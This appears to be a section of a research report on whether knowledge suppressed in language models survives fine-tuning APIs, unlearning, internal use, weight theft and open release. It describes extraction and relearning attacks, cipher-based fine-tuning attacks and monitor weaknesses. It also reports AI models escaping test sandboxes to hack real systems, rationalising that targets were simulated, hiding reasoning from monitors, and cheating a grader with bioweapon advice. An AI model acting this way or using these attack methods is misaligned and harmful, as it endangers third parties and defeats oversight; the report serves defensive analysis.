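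### Copyrighted books after fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence on what hidden knowledge customers can recover by fine-tuning concerns novels. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own APIs, and DeepSeek V3.1, an open model, through the training service Tinker.

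They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise every excerpt in about half as many words. They then trained the models to turn the summaries back into excerpts. To test a model, they gave it summaries of a book left out of this training and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. Each prompt contained the summary, the author's name and a word count. A company that sells a writing assistant might train a model in much the same way, so a provider would have little reason to suspect the job.

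For 30 of the books, the training data consisted of other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, it consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami.

The main measure is coverage:

coverage = covered words / all words in the book

A word counts as covered if at least one attempt reproduces it within a run of five or more consecutive words from the book. The run may come from anywhere in the book, including parts the prompt didn't describe. Liu and colleagues discarded stretches that also appeared in the summary, because the model could have copied those from the prompt.

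Before tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and it never produced more than 26 consecutive words of any book. Chance alone could explain that coverage, since the tuned models' output averaged 11.1% when compared with unrelated books.

After tuning, average coverage across the three models rose to 35.2% for books by authors the models had trained on, and to 48.5% for books by other authors when the models had trained on Murakami. The second figure may be higher because that group contains more bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity. For a few books, the models reproduced around 85% to 90% of the words.

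The table gives coverage for some of the books in the Murakami experiment, with the longest unbroken passage from a single attempt in brackets.

| Book | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% (394 words) | 75.9% (338) | 63.3% (128) |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% (467) | 67.0% (76) | 57.2% (305) |
| *The Kite Runner* | 73.7% (165) | 62.3% (51) | 59.0% (194) |
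| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 72.3% (425) | 70.8% (326) | 50.6% (244) |
| *Sapiens* | 68.1% (327) | 85.1% (445) | 74.4% (393) |
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% (15) | 29.0% (36) | 26.1% (15) |

The coverage scores make memorisation look more extensive than it is. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words came from runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% came from passages of 50 words or more, so these long passages made up about 3% of a typical book. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words. The chance level of 11.1% is probably too low, because unrelated books share neither characters nor plot. The long passages are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the coverage scores. These scores also can't be compared with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who counted only much longer passages.

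Prompting a fine-tuned model with summaries of a novel would be a useless way to pirate it, because the user would need the book to write the summaries and to tell which of the hundred attempts was accurate. Honest customers have more reason to worry, because someone who wants new fiction in a certain style could publish another author's sentences without having asked for anything like them. Of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. Summaries of 23 different parts of *Midnight's Children* all led to the same excerpt.

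### What the controls show about refusal training

Murakami's novels don't contain *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the tuned models must have learned its text earlier. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random pairs of authors and got similar results. Tuning the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as tuning on Murakami had. Tuning on machine-generated stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages.

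The paper's explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data and the machine-generated stories were not, and that training a model on text it has already seen reconnects it with other text it stored at the same time. That is plausible, but the comparison uses a single test book, and the generated stories presumably differ from Woolf's novels in more ways than their absence from the original data. Whether or not the explanation is right, a provider can't solve the problem by rejecting copyrighted training data, because training on Woolf's public-domain novels also brings out stored text.

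Coverage changed with each stage of training in Llama 3.1 405B. The base model, which Meta had trained only to continue text, reached coverage of up to 92.0%, with passages of up to 2,680 words. In the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

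So the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant had suppressed the books without removing them. Refusals were only part of this suppression. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o agreed to expand the summaries but wrote its own, rather florid version of each scene. A developer who saw only that output might well have concluded that the model didn't know the books.

Leaving the books out of the original training data would prevent this if the developer also found the other copies on the web. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages from each book. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, which they take as evidence that the models trained on complete, probably pirated copies. But when they ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Dropping the pirated copies would therefore leave most of the long passages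 in the training data.

### What the books leave open about filters

Gemini's scores are lower for some books because Google's output filter kept working after the customer fine-tuned the model. When the filter detected a book, the API returned an empty answer with the label "RECITATION" and the book's title. Liu and colleagues saw this with *The Hunger Games*, *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens* and several other books.

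The filter may explain why Gemini's longest passage from *The Hunger Games* was 76 words, when the other two models produced passages of over 300. But the filter also blocked answers from *Sapiens*, and Gemini still reproduced more of that book than either of the others, including 445 words in a row. With a hundred attempts at every excerpt, a filter that catches most copies can still let a lot of text through. Outsiders can't run the same tuned model with the filter off, so they can't measure how much text the filter blocked.

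Liu and colleagues suspect that better filters might not solve the problem, but their results don't show whether they would. OpenAI's API returned 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, so any filter it had either didn't check for such passages or checked for them poorly. A stricter filter could have caught the long passages, as with the books extracted from closed models. It would have missed the short runs that make up most of the coverage, but those are much less useful to anyone who wants the book.

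For copyrighted text, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on refusal training at a fine-tuning API, but much weaker evidence against relying on a filter.

### Private facts and the effect of unlearning

A private fact is harder to filter than a novel because the provider may not know that the model holds it. An attacker trying to revive such facts might need to train the model on similar ones, such as other people's real addresses. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could supply its own training examples instead.

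Researchers had six small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, memorise 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses derived from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's emails. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia text, after which the models gave fewer of the addresses correctly. The team reserved 100 pairs as targets.

The attack asks the model for several answers to each of a list of names and discards any that don't look like email addresses. For each remaining answer a to a question q, it computes

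loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and aₜ is the token at position t. A low loss means that the model considers the answer likely. The attacker keeps the 50 answers with the lowest loss, right or wrong, and trains the model on them with LoRA, a cheap method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones alone.

This raised the share of target addresses that the models gave correctly by 6 to 21 percentage points. It also worked on the two models that Li and colleagues retested with invented names, a test in which none of the 50 answers was a target address.

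Training on wrong answers can help because of how training moves the weights. Let g(S) be the gradient of the loss on the selected answers, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and g(T) the gradient for the hidden addresses. A small training step of size η changes the loss on the hidden addresses by about

−η · g(T) · g(S)

so if the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on one set also makes the other more likely. The two sets need not share a single address.

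Li and colleagues ran several further tests on one of the models, GPT-2 Medium. The figures are percentages of the targets.

| State of the model before the attack | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the addresses, then trained on Wikipedia | 42.0 | 63.0 |
| Never saw the target addresses | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Memorised random codes in place of real addresses, then trained on Wikipedia | 1.0 | 1.0 |
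| Memorised the addresses, then moderate unlearning | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Memorised the addresses, then stronger unlearning | 32.0 | 32.0 |

The second row shows that the attack depends on what the model learned earlier, because the same added weights did nothing for a model that had never been trained on the targets. That model got 13% by guessing, since an address often contains its owner's name.

The third row suggests that this attack would probably not recover a phone number, which has no more connection with its owner's name than a random code has. An attacker with real examples may do better. In an earlier version of the experiment, with addresses from outside Enron, the model's own answers raised recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7%, but real addresses of other people raised it to 80.7%. Those addresses followed patterns that phone numbers lack, so it is unclear whether a customer with a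 phone book could recover a stranger's number.

The last two rows are the best evidence here that changing the weights can help. The unlearning method was negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely but, unlike plain gradient ascent, limits how far it pushes. After unlearning, the attack recovered almost no additional addresses, compared with another 21 from the model that had only been trained further on Wikipedia.

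That result covers only one small model, one unlearning method and one attack. The unlearning was also incomplete. Even after the stronger version, the model still gave out 32% of the addresses when asked, well above the 13% that a model could guess. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it would want to see the same test with real addresses as the training data.

The attack may also be harder to carry out through a commercial API, because it requires the probabilities of all the tokens in the answers, which a provider can withhold. But withholding them might not be enough. When Li and colleagues picked 50 of the model's answers at random, which takes no probabilities, GPT-2 Medium still went from 42% to 53%.

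### Reapplying an unlearning update

Other unlearning methods have done badly against heavier training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* presents a method called K-FADE and tests it on Zephyr 7B, an open model. The method looks for a change to the weights that makes the forget set less likely while disturbing other outputs as little as possible:

change = η · G⁻¹ · ∇L(forget)

Here ∇L(forget) is the direction that most increases the model's error on the forget set, and G measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the outputs the model should keep. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the change most for the combinations that most affect those outputs. K-FADE lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

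The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model for 200 steps of eight examples each. Training on harmless biology papers restored nearly all the biology knowledge. With two older methods, RMU and ELM, even ordinary Wikipedia text was enough, though K-FADE resisted that better. This was far more training than Li and colleagues used, and it changed all the weights rather than adding a few, which may be why unlearning failed here but not in their tests.

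A provider that hosts the tuned model has a remedy that a developer of an open model lacks. It can save the change that unlearning made to the original model and add it to each customer's version after training:

w(new) = w(tuned) + [w(unlearned) − w(original)]

where w stands for the full set of weights. Once the provider has computed the part in brackets, it can use it for every customer, and each use costs only an addition. In the tests, this lowered the biology score again, even when the customer had trained directly on some of the forbidden documents. The saved change from K-FADE worked better for this purpose than those from RMU and ELM.

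The same addition might help when someone asks a provider to erase her address after customers have already tuned their own versions of the model. The provider could compute one weight change and add it to every version. Nobody seems to have tested this for single facts, and the knowledge might remain in the weights. A model that relearns a subject after 1,600 examples hasn't lost it, so the reapplied change only suppresses the knowledge inside the weights until the next training run.

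The experiment measured how much hazardous biology the tuned model knew, but a customer will also care whether the new skill survives when the provider reapplies the correction. K-FADE sometimes makes a model produce gibberish about virology, cell biology and genetics, so a company that tuned a model on its own biology data could get back a worse model than it started with. The simulated attackers also didn't know that the provider would reapply the correction. A customer who expected it might look for training data that makes the correction less effective.

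The researchers say plainly that the method doesn't protect open weights, whose holders can simply leave out the last step.

### Watching the tuned model

Providers usually run a classifier over the customer's data and reject datasets with too much harmful material. Screening examples one at a time cannot catch examples that are harmless individually but together teach a model something harmful, so the provider also has to monitor what the tuned model does.

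The cipher paper studies customers who train a model to communicate in cipher, so that neither the questions nor the answers look harmful to a person or an ordinary filter. Filters that check only the text are therefore of little use against such a model.

The researchers built a benchmark with seven models tuned for such attacks and a larger set tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins. They compared three kinds of monitor. The first was a separate, unmodified model that checked the inputs for hidden messages. The second was the tuned model itself, which can decode the messages but which the attacker may have trained to give the wrong verdict. The third was a linear probe, the same kind of low-compute calculation on a model's activations that Anthropic uses in its closed API. The probe doesn't have to decode the text, because the tuned model has to interpret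 a request to answer it, and this seems to leave traces in the activations.

The probes detected over 99% of the attacks, including attacks written in codes held out of the probes' training data. They also gave fewer false alarms than the other monitors at any given detection rate. One probe worked across models fine-tuned on different data, which is encouraging because a provider could hardly train a new probe for every customer.

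The false-alarm rate was still "low to moderate", which may be too high for a busy service. The researchers also found that a model represents harmfulness in at least a hundred separate activation directions, so a single probe could miss an attack that uses a direction it doesn't check. They trained the probes only against coded messages, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside other safety tests.

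A probe like this doesn't stop a model from reproducing novels or phone numbers. It detects harmful requests, and a request to expand the summary of a love scene isn't harmful.

### Who can still fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to the public. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027, according to an OpenAI email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

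The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's main products. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, complained that the company offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. If that is right, ordinary customers have never been able to tune GPT-6 through this service. This limits the danger from hazardous knowledge, because older models are less capable. It reduces privacy and copyright risks less, because an older model can store a phone number or a novel as well as a newer one can.

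Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI programming, reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A provider probably knows more about a business with a contract than about someone who signed up with an email address, which makes misuse riskier for the customer. But this doesn't make accidents less likely, and the copied novels show that a customer can get suppressed text out of a model without bad intentions.

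Customers who lose access to OpenAI's service can also fine-tune an open model on their own machines, where no provider can screen their data or reapply an unlearning update.

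## Internal use and stolen weights

A company with a well-filtered public API also has copies of the same model that run without the filters. Its researchers and testers use these copies, and a thief who gains access to the right server can steal the weights without the filters. The public safeguards don't apply in either case, even though the company hasn't released the weights to the public.

### Why unguarded versions exist

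A model's internal users are more numerous and varied than the word "internal" suggests. They include the researchers who train it, outside organisations that test it before release, and contractors who rate its answers. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access at Anthropic through the platforms that collect such ratings. Many internal users are AI agents. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for agents on this scale.

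Testers need versions of a model without filters because a blocked answer doesn't show what the model could have done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this reason for running such tests without the safeguards on released models. Some outside partners also get versions with fewer safeguards for defensive security work. Developers also need unfiltered versions to check whether unlearning has worked.

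The amount of protection that remains varies. In the tests Anthropic describes, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. The company sometimes also uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. OpenAI said the models in one of its tests had "reduced cyber refusals".

Access rights, logs and monitoring have to replace the missing safeguards. Access rights determine who can use which version of the model, and logs record what each user does with it. A monitor, usually another model, checks the logs, or the work as it happens, for trouble. Logging doesn't change a model's answers, so a developer can leave it on when the filters are off, though Anthropic failed to do this for almost a year.

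### Eleven months without filters or logs

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's feedback platforms, because a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with one of its vendors.

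After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

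This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single infiltrator. About 378 of the flagged conversations came from red-teaming, where Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden. If one in ten of these had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all the malicious ones about 4% of the time, compared with about 74% if one in a hundred had been.

A second failure on the same platforms let a few contractors obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biology classifiers.

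Removal would have helped in both cases. A model that lacks the knowledge needed to make a pathogen can't give it to a contractor, even if a wrong setting has turned off the filters without anyone noticing. Anthropic also said that finding the first gap made it more likely that similar ones existed elsewhere. Other large developers may well have such gaps, though none has published a comparable review.

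### Tests that reached the open internet

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

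Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI also reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners.

OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented much of this, but it hadn't applied them to the test. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure under similar conditions, and found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had improved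 the monitor with the incident in mind, so the version that existed in July might have done worse.

Both companies now monitor more of their internal work. Anthropic has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

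Monitors can fail too. For a longer assessment of its incidents, published in September, Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the bad behaviour. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

### What missing knowledge would have changed

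Anthropic's assessment traces the incidents to two faults, neither of which is knowledge that a developer could remove. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its targets were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its incident, varying the evidence that the environment was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement. If so, the company made its models less reckless without removing their knowledge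 of hacking, though 30% is still far too high.

Removing that knowledge would be difficult anyway. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported first, the models mostly used basic techniques that any competent programmer should know about, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's models found security flaws that nobody had reported, so deleting their knowledge of known flaws would not have stopped them. Once online, they could also look up what they didn't know, and some read the published paper and code for their own test.

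Ignorance may have made matters worse in one respect. Mythos 5 argued that it must be in a simulation partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified its internet connections, which were genuine, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model that knew more about the present might have found this harder to believe. Roger suggested removing most facts about a model's own situation, which might make such mistakes more common. But the later assessment weakens this point, because it treats the model's stated belief as biased reasoning, and a biased model might have found another excuse.

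Roger's argument that missing knowledge would limit a misaligned model seems stronger for biology than for hacking. To see what flawed training could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat at. The resulting model gave advice on building bioweapons to get a high score from the program grading it. Removing the relevant biology from the model would have made this advice less dangerous, although the model would have been just as willing to cheat.

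### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some developers already keep strong models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

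Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it. But the employees' main worry, as Mills describes it, is that the models are hard to control even in internal tests and sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors. Withholding a model from the public doesn't solve that problem, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

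The company's own record supports this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's August report, lists a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. An internal model may have fewer users than a public one, but those users may have more access to the company's systems and face fewer filters.

Internal use also weakens the objection that doctors and biologists need the removed knowledge. A company that uses a model only to write code and study AI could remove the model's knowledge of virology without harming that work much. It would lose more if it also wanted the model to make medical discoveries. Mills reports that some people favour giving outsiders access to frontier models through products for science, mathematics and business. With such access, the objection would apply again.

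### Separate versions for separate users

A developer could keep one version of a model with the hazardous knowledge and another without it. Roger's essay suggests that models working on defences should keep the knowledge that defenders need. Gradient routing could in principle produce both versions from a single training run. The developer would keep the full network for specialists and make a copy for general use with the part that holds the hazardous knowledge deleted.

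Anthropic instead uses one model for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards for each. This is cheaper than maintaining two models, and the safeguards are easy to adjust. But a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's abilities.

Separate versions would reduce that risk only if the complete one were harder to steal. A public service has to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. A version for a few dozen specialists could run on a closed network in one guarded building. If the developer stored both versions on the same servers, the thief would take the complete one, and removing the knowledge from the other would not protect against theft. Old checkpoints create the same danger, so the developer has to delete them or guard them as carefully as the complete version.

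Separate versions also help with internal access. Most contractors who rate answers don't need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more transmissible. If they had used the reduced version, Anthropic's missing filters would have mattered much less. Testers who check the biology safeguards would still need the full version.

### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of a theft depends on who attempts it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sets out a widely used scale of security levels (SLs), each of which includes the measures from the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in.

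| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
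| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on weights being much larger than answers. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. That is enough for a lot of text, but copying the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without hampering legitimate use. Even if they do work, they can't protect a single fact such as a phone number, because it fits into one short answer.

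SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer limits access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Keeping weights on researchers' laptops would fail even SL2, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still did this.

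RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Its publication doesn't mean that any developer has built what it describes.

### What developers say, and what has leaked

Anthropic's August account of its security work and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describe individual improvements but don't say which RAND level either company meets. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI says it is tightening access to weights and isolating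 risky work from the internet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was keeping many research jobs paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

Several of these steps, especially the reduction in access, resemble what RAND recommends for SL3. But RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a list of improvements can't establish that a security level has been reached. Anthropic says that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. If those attackers include the leading state groups, SL3 would not be enough.

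The attackers may now include the models themselves. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. Anthropic says it has to plan for the risk of its models hacking their way out of its systems, as well as for ordinary theft. It also says that none of its models copied itself elsewhere in the three incidents it reported in July.

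RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first involved Meta's language model in 2023. The second involved a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a later theft or leak of a frontier model's weights by December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most operations by the best-resourced states, and skilled intruders often remain undetected for years.

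### When removal is worth its cost

A developer can estimate what removal would gain against theft by multiplying three numbers:

G = p × H × r

Here p is the chance that the weights get out while the model still matters. H is the harm that the knowledge would then add to what the thief could do using other models and sources. The last factor, r, is the share of that harm that removal still prevents after the thief retrains the model. If unlearning only hid the knowledge and a short training run restores it, r is close to zero. It is also zero if the thief takes a checkpoint from before the removal.

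The next table applies the formula to hazardous biology and to a thousand people's private phone numbers. All the figures are illustrative. The harm figure for biology is an average across thieves, most of whom would probably never try to make a weapon.

| | Hazardous biology | 1,000 private phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weights get out (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Additional harm (H) | $10 billion | $1 million |
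| Share still prevented after retraining (r) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Expected gain (G) | $200 million | $47,500 |

The harm, H, affects the result more than any other factor. The chance of theft is the same in both columns because the biology and the phone numbers are in the same file. Removal works more than twice as well for the phone numbers, because a thief can't restore them without already having them. But the assumed harm from the biology is 10,000 times greater, so the expected gain from removing it is still about 4,200 times greater. H is also the hardest factor to estimate. Sensible people might disagree about the chance of theft by a factor of ten, and about the harm from a stolen model by a factor of a thousand.

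The developer has little control over H except by deciding what to remove, so the practical decision often depends on r. If removing the biology costs C, counting both the computing and the lost usefulness to honest biologists, it is worthwhile when

r > C / (p × H)

Given the figures above, removal that costs $50 million has to prevent at least 10% of the harm to justify its cost. Filtering the training data might achieve that, but an unlearning method that a thief can reverse in an afternoon would not, even if it were very cheap.

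For the phone numbers, the expected gain is $47.50 per person. That would never cover the cost of retraining a large model, though it might cover a program that strips phone numbers from the next model's training data. The calculation leaves out any legal duty to the people concerned, which might require removing the numbers even if the expected harm were tiny.

Multiplying the averages becomes misleading when the developer improves its security, because the thieves who are hardest to stop are probably also the best at retraining. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of theft by criminals or insiders, against whom removal prevents half the harm, and a 1% chance of theft by a state that can completely undo the removal. The expected gain is again $200 million. If better security cuts the first chance to 0.4% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 1.4%, and the formula with r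 still at 0.40 gives a gain of $56 million. The correct figure is $20 million, because most of the remaining risk is theft by the state, which removal doesn't hinder.

Good security therefore reduces the value of removal by more than it reduces the chance of theft. A state might have its own weapons experts and gain little from the model's knowledge of biology, which would also lower H. Removal keeps more of its value if the thief sells or publishes the stolen file, because people who could never have broken into the developer's servers would then have the weights, and many of them would not know how to restore what the developer had removed.

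Removal can't replace security in the same way, because a stolen model keeps every ability the developer left in. After the incidents of 2026, the ability to break into other computers looks like one of the most dangerous, and a developer can hardly remove it from a model that has to write secure software.

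## Open release

People on both sides of the argument about suppression accept that anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters. The case for removing knowledge before release therefore depends on whether the removal lasts when other people train the model further. Unlearning applied to a finished model has mostly failed to last. Keeping the relevant material out of the training data has worked much better, although an attacker with enough of that material can still teach it to the model.

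### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning can be hard to interpret. If a model answers questions about viruses after an attacker has trained it on virology papers, it may have recovered hidden knowledge, or it may have learned the answers from the papers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger describe a test that separates these explanations:

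1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on the facts in T.
5. Ask it about the facts in V.

The facts in T can't teach the model those in V. If the model gets V right after training on T, the answers must have been in the weights already, and the training only stopped the model from suppressing them.

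Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. Their example is the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. If its founders had waited until 1949, successful unlearning would still produce the same weights, apart from the random variation in any training run. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a substitute.

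They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, putting 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test, so a method couldn't succeed merely by spoiling one format. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

For facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested: gradient ascent combined with training on retained material, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts included dates and answers to general exam questions and to WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. These figures cover only models whose accuracy on other material had fallen by 5% or less. Even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on other material down to 25%, the level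 of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model without the knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 53% after retraining, the recovery rate is 88%. But the unlearned model has kept 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%, so the knowledge is still far from removed.

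### The invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger also used facts they had added to the model by fine-tuning it on made-up names with random years of birth. In the first version of their paper, retraining recovered these as well. A peer reviewer then prompted them to discover that some names had mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays. They announced the correction in the comments on Roger's essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*.

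With the corrected data, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. The recovery rate is a ratio, so it isn't directly comparable to this accuracy, but the two are close if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have removed almost all of the model's knowledge of the birthdays.

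The test can probably detect facts of this kind when they are still in the weights. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger hid birthdays on purpose. They trained only the first half of the model's layers until it knew 98% of the birthdays, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, and retraining soon brought it back to 83%.

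The correction affects how to read much other research. The TOFU benchmark also uses fine-tuning to add its facts about invented authors, so success on it may be little evidence of how well a method works on knowledge from the original training. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues likewise found that models respond differently to unlearning depending on which stage of training the facts came from.

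It is less clear why the birthdays were easier to remove. Roger suspects that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which later training easily reverses. A commenter suggested instead that random facts are easier to remove because the model has to memorise each one separately. Roger called this plausible, but said that the exact years of historical events also seem unrelated to one another, yet unlearning removed those no better than it removed exam knowledge.

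The answer matters for a phone number that a model learned from an old web page. If Roger is right, the number will be hard to remove because it was in the original training data, but if the commenter is right, it may be fairly easy to remove because phone numbers are nearly random. The birthdays don't show which explanation is right because they were both random and added late. To find out, someone would have to scatter random facts through the original training data and then try to make the model unlearn them.

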